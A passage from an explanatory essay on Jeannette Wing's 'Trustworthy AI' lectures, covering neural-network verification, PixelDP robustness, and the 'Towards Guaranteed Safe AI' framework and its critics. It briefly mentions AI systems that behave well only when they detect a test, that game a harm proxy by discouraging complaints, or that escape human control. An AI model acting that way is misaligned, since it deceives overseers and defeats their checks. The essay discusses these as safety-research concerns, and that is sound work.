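- If b is below 0, then b⁺ = 0. The apple score is 2p + 3q, which is at least 11, and the orange score is −2(2p + 3q), which is at most −22.

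"Apple" wins either way, and this time the proof needs no enclosing lines. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose input may have either sign, so 30 of these ReLUs could produce more than a billion cases. At that rate, a verifier 200 times faster can handle only seven more such ReLUs in the same time.

Jana described how his group dealt with this in a talk at a Columbia Center of AI Technology (2022) symposium on 17 October 2022. The group's verifiers quickly calculate bounds for each part of the problem and keep splitting it into smaller parts. They also adjust the enclosing lines to tighten the bounds, which reduces the number of splits.

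The fruit example shows why that helps. The lower line for b⁺ can have any slope from 0 to 1, not just 21/22, and still stay below the ReLU. A slope of 1 raises the lower limit of the orange score from −35.86 to −35, and a slope of 0.6 reduces the upper limit of the apple score from 15.95 to 15.6. Both new limits are exact. For a large network, the program searches for good settings by gradient ascent, making repeated small changes that improve the bound. This avoids slower optimization software and runs well on graphics processors.

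The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, had the highest total score in the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. So the field had moved well past the method on Wing's slide by the time she showed it at HotSoS. But faster verifiers do not solve her problem of unseen data, because someone must still state which inputs the proof should cover.

### PixelDP and robustness by construction

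Wing's other robustness example, PixelDP, builds the guarantee into the network. Mathias Lecuyer developed it with four colleagues, two of whom, Daniel Hsu and Jana, later wrote the fairness paper with Wing. Her 2022 slide still lists the PixelDP paper as due to appear in 2019, another sign that she had made few changes to her older slides.

PixelDP applies differential privacy to images, treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. It adds a layer of random noise to the network, so that two images that differ only slightly produce nearly the same distribution of outputs.

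Suppose the noise is strong enough that no change to the image up to a chosen size can more than double or halve the probability of any set of outputs. If each label's score lies between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to its average over many runs with fresh noise. If "stop sign" averages 0.8 on the original image and the next-highest label averages 0.1, then after any permitted change "stop sign" still averages at least 0.4 and the other label at most 0.2, so the answer cannot change. But if the averages were 0.6 and 0.3, "stop sign" could fall to 0.3 and the other label could rise to 0.6, so there would be no guarantee.

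In general, when the noise limits changes in probability to a factor of e^ε, the guarantee holds if

average score of the top label > e^(2ε) · average score of the next label

PixelDP also allows a weaker form of differential privacy with a small extra term, which makes the condition slightly stricter.

The proof does not depend on what the rest of the network does with the noisy numbers, because no later calculation can undo differential privacy. The method therefore avoids the rapid growth in the number of cases that a verifier must check. However, it must run the network many times to estimate the averages, so each classification takes longer and the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time, and some images will not qualify for it.

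The noise makes the network less accurate, and a stronger guarantee needs more of it. The simplest version adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, directly to the pixels. To keep changes in probability within a factor of e^ε, the average size of the noise on each pixel must be

(total permitted change, summed over all pixels) / ε

If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the factor is 2, which makes ε about 0.69, a permitted change totaling 0.1 requires average noise of about 0.14 per pixel. A permitted total of 1, enough to turn one pixel from black to white, requires about 1.44, which is more than the whole pixel range. Other kinds of noise suit other measures of change. The noise layer can also sit deeper in the network, but the noise must then be larger if the earlier layers magnify differences between images.

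This kind of guarantee is much better suited to faint changes spread over an image, such as the noise that made a benign skin lesion look malignant in Wing's opening examples, than to the graffiti on her stop sign. A sticker that turns 400 pixels from black to white makes a total change of 400, far more than this version of the guarantee could cover with any usable amount of noise.

### Interviews and panels

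Wing discussed the purpose of this work in a podcast interview on 9 February 2022 with Orin Herskowitz, who runs Columbia Technology Ventures, the university's office for turning research into products. According to Columbia Invents' *Jeannette Wing* (2022), she talked about why making AI trustworthy is so hard and whether people hold computers to a higher standard than they hold each other. She also discussed the National Science Foundation, where she had once directed computer science funding, and what universities can do better than companies in basic research.

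Standards matter to her formula because P has to specify how well the model must perform. If doctors miss one tumour in a hundred, "the model misses at most one in two hundred" would be a demanding but possible P, while "the model never misses a tumour" would set a standard that no doctor meets. Comparison with humans can also reveal an impossible fairness requirement, because judges face the same conflict between calibration and equalized odds as models do.

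On the day Jana described his verifiers, Wing joined an hour-long panel called "Autonomy & Trust" at the same symposium. The other panellists were a product manager from Amazon's Alexa and two researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory who studied how people and machines work together. Wing's HotSoS slides barely covered that subject. In them, she defined computing as "hardware + software + people" but AI as "data + ML model + task", which leaves out the user. In the first version of her lecture, she had asked whether users can trust a model more once it has passed a check. Neither interval analysis nor PixelDP answers that question.

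Wing also took part in panels on software assurance, at an event of the US defence research agency DARPA in December 2022, and on "Safety in the Age of Generative AI", at an event of the investment firm Zetta Venture Partners in September 2023. The second title does not necessarily reflect a new interest in safety on her part, because she had given talks with safety in the title since at least 2015 and a panel's title usually reflects its host's interests.

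## Generative AI and Guaranteed Safe AI in the talks of 2024

Wing gave her talk "Trustworthy AI" at least three times in 2024. Her curriculum vitae lists an online talk for MIT's Center for Neurosymbolic Learning Systems on 23 February and a lecture at the University of Minnesota on 25 November. Her slides survive from a keynote on 28 October at an IEEE conference on trust, privacy and security in Washington. The title slide cites her 2021 essay and a May 2024 paper she wrote with 16 others.

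In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Wing, argue that developers of powerful or safety-critical AI should have to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The risks they cite range from unfair decisions and disinformation to the possibility that AI more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. Wing's slides do not mention this last risk, and co-authoring a joint position paper is weak evidence that she shares every view in it. However, the paper explicitly links its approach to her work by listing her 2021 essay among seven "central examples".

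### Why testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests alone, because testers can miss serious failures and a system might behave well only when it detects a test. They accept that long testing can support an estimate of the failure rate. For example, they write that a driverless car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles.

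Even that claim is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. After a million miles without a failure, its makers could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times per million miles. The claim also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

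### World model, specification and verifier

The alternative has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. One simple form of the guarantee is

for every world model w in a set W: Pr_w(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ

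The probability inside each w covers quantifiable risks, while the set W covers unquantifiable ones, which the paper calls Knightian uncertainty. Ideally, the public would help decide how small δ has to be.

One of the paper's eight examples is a driverless car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. Its world model describes the rest of the car, other road users, the weather and the physical surroundings. Monitors check during the journey that the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system with a smaller set of core rules takes over.

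Such a proof can account for people even though nobody can predict exactly what they will do. In an invented example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops in two seconds, after 10 metres. The world model assumes only that no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second, which means a pedestrian can cover at most 6 metres in that time. If nobody is within 6 metres of the next 10 metres of road, the car can always stop before anyone steps in front of it, whatever the pedestrians do. A more cautious model that allows for sprinters at 8 metres per second requires an empty zone of 16 metres, and the car will have to drive very slowly along any busy street.

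### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how easy they would be to build.

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, Levels 0–5 | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
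| Safety specification, Levels 0–7 | 1: a panel of people judges by intuition | 4: logical rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier, Levels 0–10 | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated search for failures, guided by the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts a verifier as strong enough only at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, a finite search comes with a known limit on what it has missed. At Level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure.

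Among Wing's earlier examples, DeepXplore, which altered images to activate unused neurons, would be at about Level 5 on the verifier scale. The interval analysis of the apple-or-orange network would reach Level 9. Its property concerns only the network's answers, so it also holds in every possible world. But its specification is narrow and hand-written, Level 3 at best, and a network that calls every orange an apple can meet it, so a strong proof can contribute very little to safety.

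Level 5, the top grade for world models, resembles a proof that covers every possible data distribution, which Wing had already rejected. It suits a claim such as "this program sorts any list correctly" much better than a claim about pedestrians.

### How the parts fit Wing's formula

Wing's version of the verification task, D, M ⊨ P, lines up with the three parts fairly well.

| In the lecture | In the paper | Main difference |
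|---|---|---|
| Environment E, or data D | World model | D describes what reaches the model; a world model also predicts what the AI's actions cause |
| Model M | AI system | M is usually one learned model; the paper means an AI agent together with its hardware and other software |
| Property P | Safety specification | P mostly concerns outputs; the specification concerns their effects |
| ⊨ | Verifier | Both include proofs and probabilities; the paper also grades weaker methods |

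Wing's approach and the paper's are most alike in how they deal with uncertainty. Wing wants P to hold for every data distribution in some class, and the paper's approach requires the specification to hold for every world model in some set.

The match does not extend to what happens after the model gives its answer. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about inputs and outputs from those about inputs and outcomes. "The network labels this image a pedestrian" is about an output, while "the car hits nobody" is about an outcome, and proving it requires a model of brakes, roads and people. In this respect the world model is closer to the E of traditional verification than to the D that Wing put in its place. An outcome can also change the next input, which a fixed distribution D leaves out. For example, if a driverless car always gives way, other drivers may learn to cut in front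 of it.

Stating P in terms of outcomes can make it easier to write. A collision is simple to define, whereas nobody can define the correct label for every possible camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues take this point from Sanjit Seshia, one of the paper's 17 authors. The proof then has to allow for a camera network that sometimes misses a pedestrian. Wing's version of the task could supply a bound on how often that happens. In October 2024, she still listed how to combine proofs about components into a proof about the whole system as an opportunity.

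Dalrymple and colleagues also use the word "safety" differently. They explain that they mean the most important requirements on an AI's behaviour, whatever their logical form, rather than safety in the strict sense of formal methods.

### Does a world model solve the problem or move it?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three parts only shift the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had guarantees about its software, but none that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not ruin it. Both objections extend the one Wing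 had raised about her own D, that a proof may rest on the developers' mistaken assumptions.

One of the paper's co-authors answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepting that no model matches the world exactly but arguing that a model only has to be sound, which means that whatever it rules out cannot happen. The model of pedestrians above is sound if nobody exceeds the speed limit it sets, even if it predicts little else. The co-author also cited a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But it had no certified limit on its error, as the co-author conceded, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful rather than that they can be sound.

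A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physicists already have complete laws for everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. The second claim is stronger. *Limitations* admits in a footnote that perfect physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone.

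Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them where others can challenge them. That is a real advantage over a set of tests whose assumptions nobody has written down. It does not supply the missing evidence, as another of their footnotes makes clear. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will in fact be safe with probability at least

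(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the hour is 96%. If ε is one in ten thousand, it falls below 3%. The car may be far safer than that, but the proof no longer shows it. Someone therefore has to show that ε is tiny. Confirming a value of one in a million by observation, with 95% confidence, would take about three million error-free steps, or 83 hours of driving, and would assume that future driving resembles those hours, the same assumption that made the million-mile test unconvincing.

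### Short guarantees and backup systems

Dickson also doubts that guarantees can last long enough to be useful, and accuses supporters of promising failure rates of zero. The co-author replies that this is a false choice, since a verifier can also prove that the chance of some event is at most 1%. This answers the charge about zero but only part of the worry about the effort required. Proving that an AI has at most a 50% chance of escaping human control might need nearly as detailed a model of the AI and its surroundings as proving that the chance is at most 1%.

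The answer on duration is more convincing. A verifier need only check that a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, rather than approve everything a capable but opaque controller will ever do. Suppose the car from the earlier example is approaching a stationary obstacle 12.5 metres away. It travels 1 metre in each tenth-of-a-second step and needs 10 metres to stop. The verifier allows one step at full speed, which leaves 11.5 metres, and then another, which leaves 10.5. A third would leave only 9.5, so the backup brakes at once and the car stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

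In this way, repeated short checks can protect a journey of any length, provided the brakes work as modelled. If ice halves the braking force, the car needs 20 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though every check was valid. A monitor can prevent the crash only if it detects the ice before the car has to brake.

Producing the proofs was another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software required scarce expert labour, and they proposed training AI to do it. Such an AI would have contact only with mathematics and a program that checks its proofs. Better provers would reduce the labour the verifier requires, but they would not detect the ice.

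### Who defines harm?

The paper explains why a specification is hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person who follows it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid this problem, but would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking real harm once a capable system tries to minimize that number, perhaps by discouraging people from complaining.

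Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety have to specify a system's goals in some formal way, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also suggest starting with machines with a narrow purpose. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens requires no general definition of harm. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, but it would still be useful. The case for the approach is strongest for such devices and weakest for general-purpose assistants, which are closer to the advanced systems that prompted the paper.

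The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, committed £59 million to developing the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI.

### The slides of October 2024

Wing's Washington slides cite the Guaranteed Safe AI paper once, on the title slide, where the citation names three authors and leaves Wing in the "et al." No slide covers world models, safety specifications or verifiers. She may have discussed them aloud, but the formal core of the lecture is nearly the same as in her slides of April 2022. The list of properties is identical, with safety still among those inherited from trustworthy computing, and the 2020 fairness paper is still listed as "to appear".

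Most of the new material concerns generative AI, which produces text or images. Wing's list of AI's benefits now included a Columbia library tool that answers questions in ordinary language. Her example is a question about using machine learning to predict climate change in the Amazon rainforest. The tool summarizes each paper it finds, including those in German and Chinese, and explains its relevance.

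Wing added a slide titled "Large-Language Models Confidently Invent Stuff" to her examples of failures. One example is a list of references that do not exist, and the other is a patient's body mass index that a model gave although the medical record lacked the weight needed to calculate it. Both errors would suit formal checking, because a program could look up each reference in a catalogue and reject any figure that does not follow from the record. Wing did not use either as an example of the property P.

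The formal slides in fact still treat M as a classifier. Wing extended the heading "Need for Probabilistic Reasoning" with "and Reasoning over Reals", but the points about real numbers below it were already there in 2022. The one new line is

f: ℝⁿ → {c₁, …, c_k}

This describes a function that takes n real numbers, such as pixel values, and returns one of k labels. A language model does something similar each time it picks the next token (a word or part of a word), but an answer is a long series of such choices. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and few useful properties concern only one token at a time.

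In 2022 Wing named one probabilistic programming language, Stan, as a way to specify unseen data, and in 2024 she added Gen and Omega. Such languages let people write a model of chance events as a program. This change is smaller but closer to the May paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues consider these languages promising for world models.

Wing dropped two technical examples from the 2024 version, perhaps to make room or because they were old. Interval analysis is still on the list of verification tools, but without the example of the apple and the orange. PixelDP, which adds noise to make a classifier provably robust, is no longer mentioned. The 2024 version therefore shows fewer guarantees than the 2022 version, although it cites a paper about them.

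### The Belmont principles and fabricated science

The lecture now ended with ethics, a property that Wing had earlier said might never have a formal definition. She organized this part around the principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 US document on protecting people who take part in research.

- Respect for persons: a chatbot's users should always know that they are talking to a machine.
- Beneficence: a self-driving car's decision about whom not to harm calls for weighing risks and benefits.
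- Justice: risk scores in court and automated decisions in hiring should be fair.

The three examples differ in how far a proof could help. A verifier could check that a chatbot always begins by identifying itself. The justice example raises the same conflict between definitions of fairness that the COMPAS case exposed. The beneficence example concerns what happens to people after the car acts, so it is the closest Wing's slides come to the outcomes in the May paper, but she presented it as an ethical question and did not connect it to the formula.

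Her final topic was the risk that unethical people will use generative AI to fabricate scientific data in ways that are hard or impossible to detect, weakening trust in science. She argued that, at a minimum, scientists should not present AI-generated content as observations of the real world. Her source was a May 2024 editorial in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Her curriculum vitae lists the editorial among her own publications, along with a November 2024 book chapter called "Science in the Context of AI". These additions fit her job as head of research at a university at least as well as any turn towards guaranteed safety.

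The abstract for her next announced talk, the November Cray Distinguished Speaker lecture at the University of Minnesota, opens with the same paragraph that ELLIIT used in May 2022. It doesn't mention language models or the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The MIT talk took place before the paper came out.

### After 2024

Wing lectured on "Trustworthy AI" at a summer school in Oregon on 30 June 2025. Notes compiled by three students closely follow the Washington slides, from the list of properties through D, M ⊨ P to the Belmont principles. They mention that AI systems hallucinate but do not mention Guaranteed Safe AI. The notes may be incomplete, but they would probably include a major new theme. She gave the lecture again that October to a Columbia seminar on machine learning in applied physics.

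In November 2026 Wing became interim co-director of a statewide AI safety research effort based at Binghamton University. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton in January, with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY (2026), the state university system. She launched the statewide effort in November under nearly the same name. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that more than 80 researchers will take part from their home institutions, using computers provided by Empire AI, a public-private research initiative. Wing was already on Empire AI's board in 2024.

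CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the center will study whether AI systems are secure, open to manipulation, dangerous or a threat to privacy. A photo caption in Keswani's *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (2026) quotes Wing as wanting to ensure that AI "will do no harm", almost the same words she used to define safety in 2018.

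*AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the governor's office also promised independent testing of the most advanced AI systems and training for safety experts. Testing is in the lower half of the verifier scale that Wing and her co-authors published in 2024. They still recommended funding tests and proofs at the same time, because nobody knew whether the stronger methods would be ready before dangerous systems were.
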